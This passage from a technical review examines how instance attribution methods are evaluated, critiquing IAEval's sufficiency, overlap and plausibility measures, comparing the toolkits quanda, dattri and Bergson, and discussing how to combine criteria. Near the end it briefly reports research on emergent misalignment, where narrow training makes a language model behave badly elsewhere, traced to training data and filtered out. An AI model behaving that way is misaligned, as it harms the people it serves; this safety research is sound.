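More seriously, O% counts every overlap in a method's favour, including the overlap that turned out to be a fault. *quanda*, a software library for evaluating attribution methods (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024), scores overlap the opposite way. Its measure, from Barshan and colleagues, divides the number of distinct examples in all the top-k lists by the largest number possible, and higher is better. On the CIFAR-10 results above, influence functions score 0.10 and the corrected version scores 0.53.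 The library's documentation, *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, lists this kind of overlap among its sanity checks.

Neither high nor low overlap is good by itself. A method that returned random examples would do well on the measure in *quanda* because its lists would hardly overlap, and a method that returned the same list for every query would get a perfect O%. The difference between the overlap for similar queries and the overlap for unrelated ones is more informative. If representer points had an overlap of 66% for the similar SST-2 pairs and 64% for unrelated pairs with the same prediction, the examples they returned would hardly depend on the query. Gu and colleagues computed the overlap only for similar pairs.

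The two stability measures in IAEval also cover different parts of the ranking. On SST-2, representer points have an overlap of 66% but a rank correlation of 0.04. The correlation is computed on a fixed sample of 1,000 training examples, of which only about 15 would normally be in a query's top 1,000, so it mostly reflects the order of lower-ranked examples that users won't see.

IAEval measures plausibility in nearly the same way that feature similarity ranks examples. Feature similarity uses the cosine between representations from one language model, and the plausibility measure uses the cosine between embeddings from another. A method could therefore get the best possible score by searching the training set with the second model's embeddings, without any access to the classifier. The measure would also give a low score to accurate evidence that looks unlike the query, such as X-rays that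 share only a hospital's printed label with it. IAEval did not ask people whether the examples seemed sensible, so that remains unknown.

These weaknesses can combine. On MNLI, representer points tie for the highest S% and have the highest C%, overlap and rank correlation. They do poorly only on plausibility. A user who picked the method that scores best on most criteria would have chosen representer points, even though a model trained on their pooled evidence did no better than guessing. Using four criteria would not have prevented this choice, because the label alone can produce high sufficiency and completeness, and repetition can produce high overlap.

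### The pooled test and the limits of the study

The pooled test showed the shortcomings of representer points most clearly, but it is weaker evidence for the other two methods because Gu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 5,000 random examples. On ChnSentiCorp, such a sample would contain more than half of the training set, so a model trained on it might well reach an accuracy similar to the 92.8% for feature similarity.

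They also suggest that good evidence sets could reduce annotation costs and training time. But all three methods need the fully trained model to compute their scores, so someone has to label all the data and train on it first. Savings could come only later, for example when training more models on the selected examples.

IAEval's results cover only three methods and small text classifiers. Gu and colleagues left out influence functions because these take too much computation. They also left out dot-product scores, which they considered too similar to cosine scores to include. That second reason is doubtful, since the two scores gave very different results in Hanawa and colleagues' class tests. The study also doesn't cover large language models or tasks such as question answering.

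To see whether the results depend on the model, Gu and colleagues repeated the sufficiency and completeness tests with BERT on SST-2 and with ERNIE 3.0, a Chinese language model, on LCQMC.

| Dataset and model | Feature similarity, S% / C% | Gradient similarity, S% / C% | Representer points, S% / C% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 98.6 / 91.7 | 99.8 / 87.7 | 99.0 / 69.5 |
| SST-2, BERT | 98.4 / 84.8 | 99.8 / 57.5 | 80.4 / 46.3 |
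| LCQMC, RoBERTa | 97.8 / 75.0 | 98.0 / 64.1 | 65.0 / 30.4 |
| LCQMC, ERNIE 3.0 | 99.6 / 79.8 | 98.8 / 65.5 | 90.1 / 31.7 |

IAEval describes its results as consistent across models, and the methods do rank in the same order on completeness for every model. Their scores, however, vary with the model. On SST-2, gradient similarity's completeness score is 30 points lower with BERT than with RoBERTa. On LCQMC, the sufficiency score for representer points is 25 points higher with ERNIE, so the low score that helped prompt the diagnosis would have been much less striking with that model.

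### Later work

Researchers do not seem to have adopted IAEval's four measures as a set. The closest successor is the comparison in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), which cites IAEval and extends the idea of sufficiency to neurons. The paper evaluates neuron attribution, which scores the units inside a network, by keeping only the most important neurons active and checking whether the prediction stays the same. It evaluates instance attribution by fine-tuning a model on the most influential training examples and testing its predictions.

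Their experiments fill two of IAEval's gaps by including influence functions and a random control. They used three language models with 125 to 560 million parameters on tasks including MNLI and fact-checking. Models fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples did better than those fine-tuned on the same number of examples chosen by influence functions or by the dot product of gradients. This makes the lack of a random control in IAEval's pooled test more important, but it doesn't show how IAEval's better methods would have compared with one, because they use cosines.

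Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein attribute the poor results to a lack of variety in the selected examples. For one model on MNLI, the top-ten lists for all the test queries together contained only 30 of the 10,000 available training examples. A method they propose, which matches training examples to queries by the neurons they activate, selected 1,776. In a simple regression, groups of examples with more similar representations gave lower accuracy, but the regression compared only a handful of groups.

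They conclude that the examples chosen by influence functions and gradient similarity bring no benefit for explaining the final model's performance. This conclusion is too strong for explanations of single predictions, because a good training set has to cover the whole task, while the evidence for one query may rightly consist of ten near-identical examples. Pooling such evidence over many queries tests how well a method selects training data. Testing how well the method explains predictions requires keeping the queries separate, as IAEval's sufficiency measure does, and adding the control for labels.

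## Building an evaluation from several criteria

Representer points still ranked first on MNLI under IAEval's four criteria, so an evaluation also needs controls that expose a faulty measure and a rule for turning the results into a decision.

### The parts and their order

The tests below are ordered mostly from least to most compute, so that a tester can drop a method before doing hundreds of training runs to evaluate it.

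1. State the specification. Two methods with different targets can disagree without either being wrong, so the tester should write down the behaviour, the change to the data, the training process and the method's settings.
2. Run pass-or-fail checks. A ranking that stays the same when the model or the query changes can't explain one model's prediction, and finding this out takes no retraining.
3. Measure faithfulness, with error bars. Only retraining tests the effect of the data itself, and without error bars a gap between two methods may be noise.
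4. Run planted-answer tests of varied difficulty. An easy test may require nothing more than matching words, so some versions should include repeated facts, distractors and rephrased questions.
5. Measure stability. If scores change when only the attribution is repeated on the same model, the change is an error, whereas a change between training seeds may be real.
6. Test the intended use against simple baselines. Accurate scores are of little value if sorting by loss or searching for words works as well.
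7. Report the cost. Users can't judge an improvement without knowing what computation, storage and access to the model it requires.

The retraining in part 3 usually takes the most computation, but the tester needs to do most of it only once. The *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* page in the documentation for quanda, an evaluation toolkit, describes ready-made tests that each come with 100 models retrained on random subsets. Adding baselines and controls then takes little computation, because each further method needs only its own scores.

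Quirke and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the LDS in their comparison on GPT-2, such as 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC and 0.184 ± 0.015 for TrackStar. They used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling from the 400 retrained models with replacement and recalculating the LDS each time. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of retrained models is unlikely to explain the difference. But they didn't resample the 50 queries, so the intervals don't show how much the scores would vary with other queries. Resampling the queries too would help a tester generalise.

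A single dataset can be modified to test an attribution method in several ways. Bareeva and colleagues modified Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, by merging all the cat classes into one and all the dog classes into another. They also added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images and labelled 200 sketches of pandas as "basketball". With one trained model, they could check whether a method finds the right kind of cat, the images with the box, and the sketches. They tested whether a method finds wrong labels separately, using a dataset with 30% of the labels changed. The model trained on that dataset reached only 43% accuracy, compared with 56% for the first model, so including the changed labels in the first dataset would probably have weakened the other tests.

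An evaluation needs to report at least two figures for compute, one for preparation and one for each further query, because MAGIC has to repeat its computation for every query, while EK-FAC and TrackStar can reuse stored gradients.

### Why one averaged score misleads

The simplest way to choose a method is to average its results. Because the measures have different units, one first rescales each of them to run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best:

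rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The table does this for the results of Gu and colleagues on SST-2.

| Measure | Feature similarity | Gradient similarity | Representer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Completeness | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Evidence overlap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity to the query | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **Average of these four** | **0.50** | **0.70** | **0.33** |
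| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| **Average with rank correlation in place of overlap** | **0.75** | **0.70** | **0.22** |

IAEval measures stability by evidence overlap or by Spearman rank correlation, and the choice changes whether gradient similarity or feature similarity has the higher average score across the same four criteria. Gradient similarity averages 0.70 and feature similarity 0.50 with evidence overlap, but with Spearman rank correlation feature similarity averages 0.75 and gradient similarity 0.70.

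Rescaling causes much of the trouble. Sufficiency is 98.6% for feature similarity and 99.8% for gradient similarity. With 100 queries and five seeds, that gap is six predictions out of 500, but rescaling stretches it to the full range from 0 to 1. Models trained on random examples reached 28%. If that becomes the zero point, feature similarity's rescaled sufficiency rises from 0 to 0.98, and its combined score is higher than gradient similarity's, 0.75 to 0.70, even with evidence overlap included.

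The outcome also depends on which other methods are compared. Leaving out representer points turns the first average into a tie at 0.50, even though they come last in both averages.

### Ways of combining results

A minimum threshold suits a criterion, such as dependence on the query, where failure rules a method out whatever its other strengths. A threshold relative to a control, such as beating random removal, is easier to justify than a fixed LDS of 0.3, which might be easy to reach on one dataset and unattainable on a noisier one. A method near the threshold can pass by luck, so its whole confidence interval should be above the threshold.

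A weighted sum lets a strength make up for a weakness. This is reasonable when the criteria share a unit, such as when a developer can put a price on both accuracy and computing time. Deciding how many points of completeness are worth 0.1 of rank correlation is much harder. Testers who use weights should fix them before seeing the results and report how much the weights can change before a different method wins. A result can pass this check and still depend on the choice of measures. In the first average above, feature similarity would win only if completeness had at least about 65% of the total weight, with the rest shared equally. The result therefore looks robust to the weights, but replacing one measure overturns it.

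A Pareto comparison needs no weights. It eliminates a method only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On SST-2 it eliminates no method with either stability measure, because each method beats each of the others on at least one criterion. If the small differences in sufficiency counted as ties, feature similarity would eliminate both other methods when stability is measured by rank correlation. However, the correlations are between 0.03 and 0.05, which may also be too close to separate. If stability were measured by evidence overlap instead, representer points would remain because they score much higher on it, though in this case the measure rewards a fault.

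Pareto comparison works better with a few measures for which it is clear whether higher or lower is better, such as accuracy and computation. According to the documentation for the attribution library Bergson, MAGIC's scores have a correlation above 0.9 with the effects of retraining in well-behaved settings, compared with about 0.1 to 0.5 for EK-FAC and TrackStar. But EK-FAC and TrackStar need only about as much computation as one or two training runs, which is less than MAGIC needs. A Pareto comparison can therefore keep all three methods and show users how much accuracy they would gain from the extra computation.

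Another option is to publish every result and interpret the results separately for each use. A profile for each use specifies which thresholds a method must pass and which criterion to use to choose among the methods that pass.

### Two profiles: debugging and payment

The table applies this to a developer looking for faults in a classifier's training data and to a company that pays data providers according to their data's influence.

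| Part | Debugging a classifier | Paying data providers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Effect of correcting or removing examples on known errors | Effect of removing everything from one provider |
| Faithfulness | Fewer errors after repair and retraining | Accurate size of each provider's effect |
| Planted answers | Realistic wrong labels | Duplicates, and data altered to attract payment |
| Stability | Useful, but people check each example anyway | Essential, since a new seed should not change who gets paid |
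| Baseline | Sorting by loss | Retraining without each provider |
| Decisive criterion | Faults found per example checked | Accuracy for whole providers, and resistance to manipulation |

Representer points explain single predictions poorly. They look promising for debugging, but they should have no advantage over the simplest baseline, sorting by loss, because it gives the same order. On LCQMC, the examples with the steepest slopes make up 3.7% of the data and contain about 19% of the wrong labels, if the error rates in the small samples that Gu and colleagues checked hold throughout. The overlap between queries is not a problem for debugging.

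For payments, the size of a score matters as well as its rank. Scores of 10 and 1 put two providers in the same order as scores of 2 and 1 but lead to very different payments.

Duplicates cause a further problem. If two providers supply the same articles and the model needs only one copy, payments based on leave-one-out effects would be zero for both. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each provider adds over every order in which the providers could join. Here the first provider to join adds all the value, so averaging over both orders gives each provider half. Quirke and colleagues describe Shapley values as an exact solution in principle, but computing them takes 2ⁿ training runs for n training examples. Valuing eight providers instead of thousands of individual documents would take 256 runs, plus any repeats to reduce noise.

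The Shapley value is still open to manipulation. If one of the two providers registers under a second name and submits the articles again, three identical sources split the credit equally, and that provider's share rises from a half to two thirds. A payment scheme therefore needs tests with disguised copies, and a method that fails them is unsuitable for payments, however well it predicts the effects of data submitted honestly.

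### Testing the measures themselves

Evaluators can check a measure by applying it to rankings of known quality. A random ranking puts the training examples in a new random order for each query, and a constant ranking uses the same order for every query. Neither explains a prediction, so both should score lower than an accurate method on a good measure.

| Measure | Random ranking | Constant ranking |
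|---|---|---|
| LDS | About 0 | Above 0 only if some examples affect most queries alike |
| Model randomisation test | Passes | Fails |
| Overlap for similar queries (IAEval) | Chance level | Perfect |
| Share of distinct examples (quanda) | Close to the best possible | Worst possible |
| Stability across seeds | About 0 | Perfect |

A measure that ranks random or constant lists first can serve as a pass-or-fail check, but it shouldn't decide which of two methods is better. The share of distinct examples is one such measure. In the CIFAR-10 test by Barshan and colleagues, the lists together had as many places as there were training images, so random lists would score about 0.63 (1 − 1/e), while relative influence scored 0.53.

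Exact retraining gives a reference for the upper end of the scale. On a small dataset, a tester can remove each example in turn, retrain over many seeds, and score the measured effects as if they came from an attribution method. The tester should use separate training runs to measure the effects and to evaluate them, because shared noise would inflate the score. If the exact effects reach an LDS of only 0.6, a method that scores 0.5 is doing well. If an approximation scores higher than the exact effects, the measured effects may be too noisy, or single removals may be the wrong reference for a test that removes half the data.

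Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) also used controls of known quality in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They studied uncertainty attributions, which score each part of an input by how much it adds to the model's uncertainty. They ran a network many times with random parts of the network switched off, explained each prediction, and used the variance of these explanations as the score. In theory, this works for deterministic methods such as Integrated Gradients, but not for versions of SHAP and LIME that rely on random sampling, because the sampling adds its own noise. They deliberately included both kinds and expected a good measure to rank the sampling-based methods lower.

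The table shows some of the results on Wine Quality, a dataset that describes each wine by 11 numbers. Feature flipping replaces the highest-scoring features and tracks the model's uncertainty. Relative input stability measures how much the scores change after a small change to the input.

| Measure | Better | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, rank correlation | Higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
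| Repeatability, cosine | Higher | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Relative input stability | Lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |

Relative input stability failed the check because it ranked SHAP first. The two versions of repeatability also produce very different results for SHAP, whose scores look almost random by rank correlation but nearly as repeatable as those of Integrated Gradients by cosine. This is probably because variances are never negative, and vectors without negative entries tend to have a high cosine even when unrelated.

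Schiller and colleagues also checked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one input to the next. For feature flipping, the average rank correlation between inputs was 0.845 on Wine Quality but 0.261 on MNIST, so a measure that is consistent on one dataset may not be on another. Researchers evaluating instance attribution can run the same check across queries, but it tests only whether the rankings are consistent, not whether they are correct.

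Two of their measures, both meant to test whether added uncertainty shows up in the scores, were almost uncorrelated. The researchers take this as a sign that the measures capture different aspects of the same property, but it could also mean that one of the measures doesn't work. One of them gave every method a negative score on MNIST, and the researchers suspect that its design may be at fault.

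### What carries over from scoring input features

These controls carry over easily to training examples, and so does the need to state assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that feature scores have meaning only relative to choices such as what counts as the absence of a feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Scores for training examples similarly depend on the choice of behaviour, intervention and training process.

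Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The proof is a reason to expect trade-offs elsewhere, but it concerns input features, so applying it to training data would take a separate argument.

Deletion tests designed for feature attribution apply only partly to instance attribution. A test can't simply remove a pixel, so it replaces the pixel with a blur or default value, and the resulting image may look like nothing in the training data. Schiller and colleagues warn that this can add uncertainty instead of removing it. Deleting a training example is much clearer because it leaves an ordinary, slightly smaller training set. However, measuring the effect requires retraining, which takes far more computation than a second prediction and adds noise.

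Compactness is a poor criterion for training data. Schiller and colleagues measure it by entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. They treat lower values as better because people can take in only a few features at once. But a prediction may depend a little on thousands of training examples, as Dai and Gifford's results on generated images suggest. In that case, a method that reported only three examples would be easy to understand but wrong. A better measure is the number of examples the tester must remove to change the prediction, without treating a smaller number as better.

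### What the toolkits cover

The open-source toolkits quanda, dattri and Bergson implement many of these tests. Of the three, quanda focuses on evaluation and includes the most tests. dattri's *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution* lists four measures, and Bergson's *Evaluation* describes the LDS and a test of fact retrieval.

| Test | quanda | dattri | Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out effects | No | Yes | No |
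| LDS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flipping predictions by removing top examples | No | Yes | No |
| Finding wrong labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding the source of a fact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finding shortcuts or a second dataset | Yes | No | No |
| Dependence on the model and the query | Yes | No | No |
| One more training step (tail patch) | Yes | No | No |
| Stability across seeds | No | No | No |
| Resistance to manipulation | No | No | No |
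| Effect on people's decisions | No | No | No |
| Cost as a standard measure | No | No | No |

None of them includes IAEval's sufficiency or completeness criteria either. Users can fill some gaps, for example by timing each method and repeating the evaluation with new seeds. Testing resistance to manipulation requires designing an attack, and testing how attributions affect people's decisions requires human participants.

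A toolkit's ready-made tests may not apply all of its measures to the same model. In dattri, only the two MNIST settings combine leave-one-out correlation, the LDS and detection of wrong labels. The other five settings have one measure each, so they can't show whether a method that does best on one criterion does worse on another. quanda covers more criteria for each dataset.

A toolkit's settings can also affect which method scores best. Bareeva and colleagues designed quanda to explain a single trained model, so their demonstration ran TRAK with one model, although TRAK does much better when it averages over several. They also limited influence functions and TracIn to the final layer to save time. They acknowledge that both choices make the attributions worse.

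Bergson offers its fact test for models that are too large to retrain many times. The test checks whether a method retrieves texts that entail a fact, so a good result is weak evidence that the method measures influence.

### When one test is enough

A developer with one fixed use can skip most of these tests and measure the intended outcome directly. Quirke and colleagues describe a case from Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who wanted to reduce emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A language model rated how misaligned each response was, and the researchers traced these ratings back to the training data. Filtering out the data they found reduced the misalignment as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, and in some cases more. If reducing this behaviour is the only goal, a plausibility score wouldn't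 change the decision, because the comparison already measures the outcome and includes a simpler alternative.

Extra criteria also make a false success more likely. Suppose each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of making a useless method look better than random. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and a researcher could then emphasise that result. Researchers can prevent this by naming one test in advance.

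The single test must match the use closely, and the developer should repeat it when the model or the kind of data changes. If the method fails, the developer can't tell from one result whether the specification, the approximation or retraining noise caused the failure, so anyone who wants to improve the method will still need the other tests.
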